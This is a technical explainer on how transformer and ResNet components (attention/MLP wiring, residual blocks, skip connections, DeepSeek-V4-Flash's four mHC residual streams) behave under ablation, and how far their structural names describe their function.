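In Llama the MLP reads a stream that already contains the attention part's output, and in GPT-NeoX it doesn't. To see how much this matters, take the two blocks of the toy network from the first section, with A(x) = x and M(x) = −x/2, and an input of 4:

| Wiring | Full output | Output without A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other (Llama) | 4 | 2 | −2 |
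| Side by side (GPT-NeoX) | 6 | 2 | −4 |

The parts are identical, but ablating A has twice the effect in the second network. nnterp's tree has `self_attn` and `mlp` in every layer and looks the same for both kinds of wiring. nnterp supports GPT-J, which also runs attention and the MLP side by side. A researcher could run one script on GPT-J and LLaMA, get different ablation effects, and attribute the difference to the attention heads when it comes from the wiring.

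Penzai loads the weights of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia models into its own transformer code, so somebody has to translate each architecture and make sure that the translation computes the same thing as the original. TransformerLens had the same drawback but has since moved away from this approach.

### Location and shape, but not function

nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* is candid about how little the names promise. nnterp guarantees that the names follow the scheme, that layer outputs have the expected shape and that the attention weights, if switched on, sum correctly. It doesn't guarantee that the model uses those attention weights as they are, because some models may transform them further before applying them.

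Even a correct name can cover parts that work differently. nnterp's list of tested models includes both LLaMA and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. In LLaMA, `mlp` is a dense network, meaning that every token passes through all of its weights. In Mixtral, it is a mixture of experts, which consists of eight smaller networks and a router that picks two of them for each token. If the router picks experts 2 and 5, the output is

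mlp(x) = g₂E₂(x) + g₅E₅(x)

where E₂ and E₅ are the experts' outputs and g₂ and g₅ are the router's weights for them. The next token might go to experts 1 and 7. The two outputs would then have the same name and the same shape, though no expert contributed to both.

Ablating `mlp` in a Mixtral layer removes the router and all eight experts at once, so researchers can't tell from a drop in the score whether one expert was responsible or several. Knowing which experts the router chose would help, but Dumas lists access to the router's scores as future work.

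Numbers carry over between models even less well than names do. Item 5 of `layers` is the sixth of 12 layers in GPT-2 small, halfway through the network, but the sixth of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, less than a fifth of the way through. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, because swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. The three neurons that turned "truth" into "lie" are therefore specific to that model, and there is no reason to expect neuron 394 to do anything similar in another.

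Researchers still have to run experiments to find out what a part does. In his tutorial for Gemma 7B, Johnson looks for induction heads, attention heads that help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. All the heads are inside parts called `Attention`, so the names don't distinguish them. Johnson picks out candidates by their attention patterns, then ablates and patches them to confirm that they are responsible for the copying.

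## The residual block: what happens when blocks are deleted or reordered

"Residual block" is a structural label, but the word "residual" also reflected an expectation that the layers inside would learn a small correction to their input. Since 2016, researchers have tested that expectation by deleting or reordering trained blocks.

### Why "residual"

In 2015, adding layers to a good image network could make it worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* compares plain networks, without skip connections, of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of the test photographs, and the 18-layer network 27.94%. The deeper network also did worse on the photographs it had trained on, so memorising them doesn't explain its higher test error. It could in principle have matched the 18-layer network by copying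 its layers and using the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged, but training didn't find that solution.

In a plain network, a few layers have to produce their whole desired output, H(x). He and colleagues had them produce only the difference between that output and the input, F(x) = H(x) − x. If a block would do best to leave its input unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero, which should be easier than getting layers with ReLUs to copy the input exactly. He and colleagues didn't expect this case to be common, but they hypothesised that the best function would usually be closer to leaving the input unchanged than to outputting zero, so F would be small.

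With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's error barely changed. Trained layers generally had smaller outputs than in plain networks, and the outputs were smaller still in deeper residual networks. "Residual" was therefore a fair description of the average block, though we can't tell from an average whether any particular block matters.

### Counting paths

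Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed reading a residual network as a collection of many networks instead of a single deep one. Their argument starts from three blocks:

x₃ = x₂ + F₃(x₂)

Replacing x₂ with x₁ + F₂(x₁) gives

x₃ = x₁ + F₂(x₁) + F₃(x₁ + F₂(x₁))

and replacing x₁ with x₀ + F₁(x₀) gives

x₃ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)) + F₃(x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)))

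The input x₀ now appears eight times, once for each path from the input to the output. At every block, a path either goes through the block's layers or takes the skip connection, so three blocks allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths and n blocks allow 2ⁿ. Deleting a block halves the number of paths. A plain network has only one path, so any deletion breaks it.

The toy network from the first section, with F₁(x) = x and F₂(x) = −x/2, has four paths. For an input of 4, the paths contribute 4 (skipping both blocks), 4 (through block 1 only), −2 (through block 2 only) and −2 (through both blocks), which add up to the network's output of 4. Deleting block 1 removes the two paths that go through it, leaving 4 − 2 = 2, as before.

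Adding up the paths separately works here because both toy blocks only multiply. Suppose block 2 computed ReLU(x − 5) instead. It would receive 4 + 4 = 8 and return 3, but if it received the two 4s separately, it would return 0 for each. Real blocks contain ReLUs, so the paths through a real network are a way of counting its connections, not 2ⁿ separate outputs that the network computes and adds up.

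### Deleting and shuffling trained blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then deleted one block at a time, without retraining the network. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer version of VGG, an older design without skip connections.

Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, whereas deleting a single block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference. The comparison is slightly uneven, since one layer is a fifteenth of the VGG network and one block is less than a fiftieth of the residual network, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

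The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which shrink the height and width of the maps and increase the number of channels. Deleting one modestly reduced accuracy. In a 200-layer network trained on ImageNet, the downsampling blocks mattered somewhat more, and the other blocks again mattered little.

Next, Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random. The error rose smoothly with the number of deletions, from 6.1% for the full network to about 20% after ten. They call this a slight drop in performance, although the network was making about three times as many mistakes. After 20 deletions, performance fell severely.

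They also shuffled the network by swapping random pairs of blocks, and the error again rose smoothly with the amount of disorder. But they could only swap blocks whose inputs and outputs had the same size, and they left the downsampling blocks in place. The experiment therefore shows that blocks between two downsampling points are partly interchangeable, but it did not test swapping an early block with a late one.

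The number of paths alone can't explain these results, because a network that has lost 20 of its 54 blocks performs badly even though it still has 2³⁴ paths, about 17 billion. Veit and colleagues argued that only the short paths matter much. Over 95% of the paths go through between 19 and 35 blocks, but training mostly relies on shorter ones. Training software adjusts each weight using a signal called the gradient, which it computes by working backwards from the error. Veit and colleagues sent this signal back along random single paths, 1,000 times for each length, and found that it shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path.

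Veit and colleagues multiplied the strength of the gradient through a path of each length by the number of paths of that length. They found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths. To check this, they trained a new network using a random 23 of its 54 blocks at each step, which kept the paths short. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%.

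Short paths are also more likely to survive deletions. If ten random blocks are deleted, a path through 5 blocks has a 34% chance of containing none of them, and a path through 17 blocks has a 1.5% chance.

### Three accounts of what a block does

Veit and colleagues compared the network to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged to get a better one. The analogy fits the smooth rise in error, because an ensemble also gets worse gradually as it loses members. But the members of an ordinary ensemble have their own weights, so removing one doesn't affect the others. In the residual network, all 2⁵⁴ paths share the weights of the same 54 blocks, and deleting one block breaks half of the paths. Veit and colleagues concede that residual networks are "not strict ensembles".

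Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) raised a different objection in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. The ensemble account doesn't explain why a block still works when it loses some of the output it normally receives from earlier blocks. They proposed that the first block in a stage, their term for a run of blocks that work at the same size, makes a rough estimate of each feature, and that later blocks improve the estimate without changing what the feature is. On this account, a block can tolerate a missing neighbour because its input is still an estimate of the same features, only a worse one.

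A third group of researchers treated the network as a dynamical system, a quantity that changes smoothly over time. In *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017), Chang, Meng and colleagues wrote the block as

x₁ = x₀ + hF(x₀)

where h is the length of a time step. This is Euler's method, the simplest way for a computer to follow a smooth curve. If the network covers a fixed stretch of time, doubling the number of blocks halves h, and each block should change its input half as much.

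| Account | A block's contribution | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | More paths, partly duplicating the others | Error rises smoothly as blocks disappear |
| Refinement | A better estimate of the same features | Within a stage, a channel keeps its meaning and its errors average to zero |
| Dynamical system | A small step along a smooth curve | Steps shrink as blocks are added, and neighbouring steps point in similar directions |

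All three accounts predict that deleting one block will usually do little harm, so the deletion experiments can't distinguish between them. Researchers had to look for predictions on which the accounts differ.

Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through ResNet-50 and measured how far each block's output was from the value the stage was converging on. In the first three stages, the errors averaged close to zero, as they had predicted, and their spread shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the early blocks output values that were too low. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows the "true" value of a feature, and using the stage's final output in its place forces the error to reach zero at the end whatever the blocks do.

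Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more exact meaning. The loss is the number that training reduces, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. When F(x) is small,

Loss(x + F(x)) ≈ Loss(x) + F(x) · g

where g shows how the loss responds to small changes in x. If g = (2, −1) and a block adds F(x) = (−0.1, 0.1), the product is −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3, so the loss falls by about 0.3. A refining block should therefore point against g. In four kinds of residual network, every block did so on average, most clearly the later ones.

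Two of the four designs had no weights on their skip connections. In these, the first block changed its input by up to twice the input's size, and deleting it severely damaged performance. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the first blocks mostly build new features and the later ones refine them. In the other two designs, including the standard 110-layer network, the weighted shortcuts between stages seem to build most of the new features. Deleting the block correctly labeled "first residual block" can therefore severely damage one residual network and be harmless in another.

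If later blocks all refine in the same way, they might be able to share a single set of weights. When Jastrzębski and colleagues shared weights from the fifth block of each stage onwards, the network did worse than a 38-layer network with about as many weights. Giving each repetition its own settings for batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs, brought the error down to 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for the original 110-layer network, which has three times as many weights. The label "refinement" therefore describes something the later blocks have in common, but the blocks aren't identical.

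Chang and colleagues found that the average size of a block's output did fall roughly in proportion as the number of blocks rose. They also used the idea to speed up training, starting with two blocks per stage and twice doubling the number by copying each block and halving h. The resulting 50-layer network had an error of 7.10% on CIFAR-10 after 67 minutes, against 7.58% after 114 minutes of ordinary training. But the copies went on training afterwards, so this success doesn't show that neighbouring blocks in an ordinary network do the same thing.

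The word "refinement" can also come from the equations alone. Shen and Cremers (2020), in *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks*, proved that a common form of residual block corresponds to what they define as a "refinement module" in a probability model. Their proof covers every block of that form, including one with random weights, so "refinement module" is another structural label and does not imply that a trained block improves anything.

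### Following a channel through three blocks

Researchers can also check for refinement by eye. A skip connection adds channel 12 of a block's input to channel 12 of its output, so a channel could keep its meaning from block to block within a stage. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) examined this in ResNet-50 for *Visualizing Residual Networks*, a student course project. They picked four channels at random in the first stage, which has three blocks (res2a, res2b and res2c), and found the nine image patches that activated each channel most strongly after each block.

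| Channel | After res2a | After res2b and res2c |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Complex patterns of lines | The same, but more selective |
| 79 | (not described) | Little change |
| 150 | Slightly curved dark lines | Loops and tighter curves |
| 210 | Nothing recognisable | Parallel lines |

Channels 12 and 150 fit the refinement account well, and channel 79 is at least compatible with it. Channel 210 looks more like a feature that appears partway through the stage. The pictures suggest that refinement is common but not universal, though they cover only four channels, and the top nine patches show only the extremes of what a channel responds to.

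A label based on a channel's responses can fit after one block and not after another. In the last stage, channel 1660 had one tandem bicycle among its top nine images after the first block, six after the second and nine after the third. (Chu and colleagues chose this example because it was striking.) "Tandem bicycle detector" would be a plausible label after the third block and a poor one after the first. Channel numbers don't correspond across a stage boundary, because the downsampling block mixes the channels, so channel 60 on one side has no particular connection to channel 60 on the other.

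### Deleting layers from language models

These experiments used older image networks, but the basic result has held up in language models. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Models with more layers were more robust. Deleting a layer removed two residual blocks, its attention part and its MLP.

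The exceptions partly carry over to language models, which have no downsampling blocks but whose first and last layers are much more sensitive to deletion than the middle ones. The effect of deletion also depends on the task. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that another team removed half of a model's layers with little effect on a general multiple-choice exam, but performance on mathematics fell. A small drop in performance doesn't prove that a layer did nothing, because other parts of the model can sometimes compensate, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

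Csordás and colleagues measured how deleting a layer affects the later layers as well as the output. They ran ten grade-school mathematics problems through Llama 3.1 70B, skipped one layer at a time, and recorded how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the later contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Layers in both halves were about equally important for the output, so measuring only the output would not have revealed this difference.

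In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens in a text and measured the effect on the tokens after them. Skipping most layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later tokens. These layers seem to adjust the prediction for the current token instead of computing results that the model uses for later ones. Csordás and colleagues also applied the classifier head to the residual stream partway through the model. These early predictions began to converge on the final prediction at around the same depth, which supports this reading.

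All of this fits the refinement account, but Csordás and colleagues had hoped to find that models solve hard problems by building on intermediate results. If so, a model should use its later layers more on harder problems. They tested this on mathematics problems of different difficulty and on questions that require several facts in sequence, with 20 examples per level, and found no increase. The samples are small, and a dataset's difficulty rating is only a rough guide to how many steps a model needs. The pattern isn't inevitable, since smaller transformers that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps.

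They also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. The larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers, so at least within this family, relative depth is a better guide to a layer's counterpart than layer number.

### Averaging or smooth steps

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) compared the old accounts directly on language models. In the Pythia models, most middle layers turn the residual stream by similar small angles, and the angle is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Chang's finding about image networks therefore holds for these language models too, but it no longer favours the smooth-steps account, because layers that average out one another's errors would produce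 the same pattern.

The two accounts imply different rates at which extra layers should reduce the loss. Suppose each of L layers makes a 1/L share of the total change, with its own independent error. The errors partly cancel, so their total is about √L × 1/L = 1/√L. The loss depends on the square of this total, so it falls as 1/L. If the layers instead follow a smooth curve, each step is off by about 1/L², the total error is about √L × 1/L² = 1/L^1.5, and the loss falls as 1/L³. Doubling the depth would cut the depth-dependent part of the loss to a half in the first case and an eighth in the second.

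Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 results from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained in different sizes, and found that this part of the loss fell as 1/L^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent. That exponent is close to what averaging would give and far from what smooth steps would give. How much this result favours averaging depends on whether the models had finished training, because in small test networks that learned to imitate a smooth process, the exponent also started near 1 and reached 3 only late in training. But Liu and colleagues also preferred averaging because neighbouring layers in the Pythia models push the stream in nearly unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth curve the directions should be similar.

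The 2026 version of the ensemble account is more modest than the 2016 version. It treats the L layers, rather than the 2ᴸ paths, as the ensemble's members. Each layer has its own weights, so the objection about shared weights mostly no longer applies. The layers are still trained together, though, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same numbers. Their results also come from models with a single residual stream, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four.

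### Naming stages and phases

If neighbouring layers do similar work, it makes sense to name them as a group. Greff and colleagues used "stage" as a structural label, since the points where the feature maps change size are visible in the code. Transformer layers usually all have the same size, so researchers must infer the boundaries between groups from the model's behaviour.

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages on the basis of eight models:

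- **Detokenization** combines nearby tokens into larger units of meaning.
- **Feature engineering** builds up features relevant to the task and the things mentioned.
- **Prediction ensembling** starts around the middle of the model and turns features into candidate next tokens.
- **Residual sharpening** removes features that add noise to the prediction.

"The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?" rightly presents its named stages as a hypothesis, because the names imply more than deleting layers can show. "Prediction ensembling", for example, implies that several parts contribute separate predictions, but a model could tolerate the loss of a layer for other reasons.

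Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, divided each of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models into three phases instead. For each layer they trained a "lens", a correction that lets the classifier head produce a prediction from the residual stream at that depth. They measured how similar the lenses of neighbouring layers were. The similarity rises, levels off and falls with depth, and they put a boundary at each end of the plateau.

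| Phase | Share of the layers | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | Adds candidates for the next token |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | Narrows down the candidates |
| Focal Convergence | 21% | Writes the winner in a form the classifier head can read |

The count of three phases comes partly from the method, which looks for one boundary in each half of the curve and so always returns three. The boundary positions are better evidence, because the method doesn't force them to agree across models. They roughly agree, though the middle phase's share varies by about 12 percentage points.

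In the deeper models, the middle phase is longer while the outer two stay nearly the same length. This matches Liu and colleagues' observation that the first and last layers behave much the same whatever the model's depth. It fits less well with Csordás and colleagues' Qwen comparison, in which all parts of the model seemed to lengthen evenly, although a roughly diagonal pattern could hide some unevenness at the ends.

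The boundaries also differ between studies. Csordás and colleagues found one sharp change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, which would fall in the middle of the longest phase described by Lombardo and colleagues. Both could be right, since the studies used different models and measurements. But "phase 2" or "the second stage" is unclear without the name of the study that defined it.

Patching can test whether a group of layers has a function of its own. Liu and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on Pythia-12b with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted the input for "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored the residual stream at one layer and one token at a time. This helped recover the prediction mainly in two groups of layers, the earlier one at the tokens of the landmark's name and the later one at "downtown". Within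 each group, the effect rose and fell from layer to layer with no clear peak, which suggests that the label "recalls where the Space Needle is" fits the whole group better than any single layer in it.

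## The skip connection: DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its four residual streams

A plain skip connection carries its input around a block unchanged, so "skip" is about as accurate as a structural label can be. But some recent language models don't use this plain form. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has four residual streams instead of one, and the path around each block mixes them.

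### One shared stream

If x passes every block unchanged, the skip connections form a single path from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, trace this design to highway networks and LSTMs, which came from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group before ResNet. People often called the list of numbers on the path an "embedding", which suggests it represents only the current token. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream", partly because they believed the list often holds information about other tokens too. They described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a table of weights.

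This description doesn't change the arithmetic, but it helps researchers split a prediction into parts. The classifier head computes a token's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the final stream. Since the stream is itself a sum, the score is one too:

score = w · x₀ + w · F₁ + w · F₂ + …

where w is the head's list of weights for that token. Suppose the text so far ends in "Barack" and the token is "Obama". If the embedding contributes 1, an attention head 5 and an MLP −2, the score is 4, and the attention head accounts for most of it. The first term is the direct path, which goes through no layers at all. It can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, and "Obama" after "Barack" is one of Elhage and colleagues' examples.

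They also multiplied one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights. The resulting "virtual weights" measure how strongly the later layer reads the earlier layer's output, however many layers lie between them.

The contributions add up exactly only if the researcher holds the stream's scaling factor fixed. Transformers rescale the stream before reading it, and the factor depends on everything in the stream. Elhage and colleagues also worked out the method on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs.

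The split fails for a more basic reason in the original ResNet, which applies ReLU after each addition. Suppose the stream starts at 3, the first block adds −5 and the second adds 4. In a transformer, the stream ends at 2, the sum of these three contributions. In the ResNet, ReLU turns the −2 after the first block into 0, so the stream ends at 4 and the contributions no longer add up to the result.

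### Several streams

Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance (2024) objected in *Hyper-Connections* that a plain skip connection fixes in advance how strongly a block's input and output combine. When the stream is normalised before each block, the deeper layers tend to receive very similar inputs and contribute little. Normalising after each block instead makes the gradient fade as it passes back through the network. Zhu and colleagues let training set the strengths. They copied the stream n times at the start of the network and added the copies together at the end.

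Each block then needs three sets of weights. The read map r combines the streams into one input for the block. The write map w sets how much of the block's output goes to each stream. The residual mixer M recombines the streams on their way past the block. The new value of stream i is

new xᵢ = (Mᵢ₁x₁ + … + Mᵢₙxₙ) + wᵢ F(r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ)

With one stream and every weight equal to 1, this reduces to y = x + F(x) again. In the version that worked best, the network computes part of each map from the streams, so the maps differ from token to token. With two streams, some settings of the maps make neighbouring layers run one after the other, as in Llama, and others make them run in parallel, as in GPT-NeoX. A model with hyper-connections can learn a mixture of these two arrangements.

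In a language model with about a billion parameters, replacing the plain skip with four streams lowered the validation loss from 2.811 to 2.781, and eight streams lowered it only slightly more, to 2.778. One stream with adjustable strengths did a little worse than the plain skip, at 2.819, so the benefit depends on having more than one stream.

Hyper-connections can make training unstable in larger models. A signal that passes through 50 blocks also passes through 50 mixers, so small amplifications multiply. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections at DeepSeek and found that the combined mixers could amplify a signal by a factor of about 3,000. The training loss jumped around step 12,000.

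Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires each mixer to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. The network makes all the entries positive, then does 20 rounds of rescaling the columns and then the rows. This only approximates the constraint, but the largest amplification fell to about 1.6. The mHC model's loss ended 0.021 below that of a model with plain skip connections, and it scored 51.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8 for the plain model. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer.

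Xie and colleagues also tested which of the three maps matters most. In the unconstrained design, the mixer alone accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss. DeepSeek then adopted mHC for its V4 models "to strengthen conventional residual connections" (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

### What the mixer preserves

Xie and colleagues describe mHC as restoring the identity mapping of the plain skip connection. A case with two streams shows how far this is true. Let the mixer's rows be (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), start the streams at 10 and 0, and ignore the blocks' own output for now:

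| Mixers passed | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.54 | 4.46 | 5 | 1.07 |

With plain skip connections, the streams would still hold 10 and 0 in the last row. The mixer preserves only their mean, and each pass multiplies the difference between them by 0.8.

Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, proved that this holds for any number of streams if the mixers are exactly doubly stochastic. The mean of the streams then follows the equation of an ordinary residual network. Differences between streams shrink at each block at a rate that depends on the mixer, except where a mixer keeps groups of streams separate. Li and colleagues call the extra width "a fading memory", which in the example lasts about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 blocks. Among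 doubly stochastic mixers, only those that leave the streams unchanged or reorder them preserve every difference.

Now suppose a block reads the starting streams with weights 0.8 and 0.2, so that its input is 8, and returns 4. With write weights of 1 and 0.5, the streams become 9 + 4 = 13 and 1 + 2 = 3. Their mean rises from 5 to 8, an increase of 0.75 × 4, where 0.75 is the average write weight.

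Elhage and colleagues' split therefore still works in an mHC model that adds its streams together at the end, if we multiply each block's contribution by the sum of its write weights. But the block's input was 8, not the mean of 5, so differences between the streams still affect what each block computes.

### Inside DeepSeek-V4-Flash

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of which it uses for each token. Each layer contains an attention block and a mixture-of-experts block, so the model has 86 residual blocks, each with its own read map, write map and mixer. Researchers at Huawei recorded all of them while the model processed 512 passages of web text, and *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

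To count how many streams a block effectively uses, they turned its weights into shares p₁ to p₄ that sum to 1 and computed

effective streams = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

The measure is 4 when all four streams have equal shares and 1 when a single stream has all the weight. The average was 2.00 for reading and 1.78 for writing. Describing this as "about two streams" can be misleading, because one stream with a share of 0.7 and three with 0.1 each also give 1.9.

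At a given block, most tokens in a passage used the same stream most heavily, but which stream this was changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 supplied most of the input at 32 of the 44 blocks in layers 0 to 21, and streams 2 and 3 did so at 36 of the 42 later blocks. At 38% of the blocks, one stream supplied most of the input and a different one received most of the output. The streams start as identical copies, but their content then diverged. Their cosine similarity (a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction) starts at 1 and averaged about 0.4 from layer 1 onwards.

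The mixers also changed with depth. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each one was from the identity, the mixer that leaves every stream unchanged. Their averages work out to about 9% of each stream coming from the other three at each block in layers 0 to 21, close to the 10% in the two-stream example. The share fell to about 2% in layers 22 to 42.

They then changed the maps in the trained model, without retraining it, and measured perplexity on web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The unmodified model's was 11.16. They also averaged the scores on six benchmarks:

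| Change | Perplexity | Benchmark average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity mixers in layers 22–42 | +1.9% | +0.04 |
| Identity mixers in layers 0–21 | +41.4% | not reported |
| Identity mixers everywhere | +42.3% | −3.28 |
| Each mixer in layers 0–21 fixed at its average | +0.2% | −0.25 |
| Three largest read weights kept | +2.4% | −0.38 |
| Three largest write weights kept | +2.7% | −0.05 |
| Two largest read weights kept | +12.1% | −2.92 |
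| Two largest write weights kept | +14.0% | −6.59 |

The model depends on its early mixers but barely needs the later ones. Although the mixers can adapt to each token, a fixed average table for each block works almost as well. Anyone tracing a signal through the early layers can therefore multiply the average tables together once instead of recomputing the path for every token.

Keeping only two streams per block can greatly reduce accuracy, depending on the task, even though the effective number is about two. With two write weights, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.8% to 58.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 85.4%. A researcher who tested only MMLU would have concluded that the other two write weights were useless. No single stream is spare across the whole model either, because each of the four is the least used at some blocks.

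As with deleting whole blocks, these tests show what the trained model relies on, not what a new model would need. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, trained small models from scratch with five out of every six mixers fixed at the identity. On held-out text from the training collection, perplexity fell from 26.22 to 25.93 in a 120-million-parameter model and rose from 24.51 to 24.54 in a 360-million-parameter one. On a different collection of web text, the larger model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15. These results suggest that a few working mixers are enough for most purposes, at least at these sizes. Zhao and colleagues' 41% may partly reflect that the later layers had adapted to streams already blended by the early mixers.

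### Similar but not interchangeable

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stream is a spare copy when another stream holds similar content. They used a 781-million-parameter mHC model that they had trained themselves. The paper takes its name from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then see whether putting it back restores the lost function.

The procedure starts with a normal run, which records the streams and fixes the three maps at their values. On a second run, the researchers set two of the four streams to zero at one layer and measure how far the model's predictions move. Then they put one of the two back. If the predictions moved by 2.0 with both streams missing and by 0.5 with one restored, the restored stream recovered 75% of the loss. Averaged over layers, the recoveries were:

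| Still missing | Stream 0 restored | Stream 1 restored | Stream 2 restored | Stream 3 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream 0 | – | 59% | 75% | 66% |
| Stream 1 | 84% | – | 81% | 82% |
| Stream 2 | 81% | 58% | – | 72% |
| Stream 3 | 71% | 67% | 73% | – |

Peng and colleagues emphasise two pairs. Streams 0 and 2 can largely replace each other, with recoveries of 81% and 75%. Streams 1 and 3 also have similar content, but restoring stream 3 recovers 82% and restoring stream 1 only 67%, an imbalance that similarity alone would not have revealed.

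The table supports that conclusion but gives less reason to single out these pairs. Restoring stream 1 recovers the least whichever stream is still missing, so the simplest explanation is that stream 1 matters less to the output in general. Streams 2 and 3 substitute for each other even more evenly than streams 0 and 2 do. Setting a stream to zero is also a harsh test, because it removes the content that all the streams share as well as the content specific to that stream. The model was also weak, passing the check for factual knowledge on only 65 of 21,919 prompts.

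### What "stream 2" means

In the small models that Alimaskina and colleagues trained, one stream supplied most of each block's input, received most of the output and grew much larger than the others. They also trained a sparse crosscoder, a tool for finding interpretable patterns in several streams at once, and from layer 4 onwards it placed most of the patterns in the same stream. With 16 streams instead of four, the imbalance was milder but still present.

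They suggest that a small early advantage reinforces itself, because a stream that receives more output grows larger and so makes up more of what the next blocks read. To counter this, they gave the copies slightly different trainable scales at the start, which reduced the imbalance and lowered the smaller model's perplexity from 26.22 to 25.65.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has no stream that dominates throughout. It is hundreds of times larger than the small models and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, compared with about 1.3 billion for them. Nobody has tested whether size, data or some other difference in training is the reason.

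The dominant stream in the small model was stream 2, and stream 2 was also one of the more influential streams in Peng and colleagues' model. This is a coincidence, because stream numbers are as arbitrary as neuron numbers. Alimaskina and colleagues point out that renumbering the streams, together with their maps, leaves the computation unchanged. Stream 2 in one model therefore doesn't correspond to stream 2 in another.

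Researchers can still find out what a particular stream does. In *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In a model with two streams, one stream kept early information about each position through the middle layers, and late layers then read it. A role label such as "memory" would fit that stream, because the evidence includes interventions on its contents.

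Designers can also assign roles to the streams. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) trained search models with half of the streams assigned to exact word matching and the other half to matching by meaning. The two halves differed clearly only in the final layers, so the label "word-matching stream" is fair there but misleading for earlier layers.

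### Where "skip" still fits

In layers 22 to 42 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, "skip connection" describes each stream's path well. About 98% of a stream passes through each block unmixed, and replacing the path with a true skip raises perplexity by 1.9%. The small exchanges between streams still accumulate. If each stream took equal amounts from the other three, a difference between streams at layer 22 would shrink to about a third of its size by the end of layer 42.

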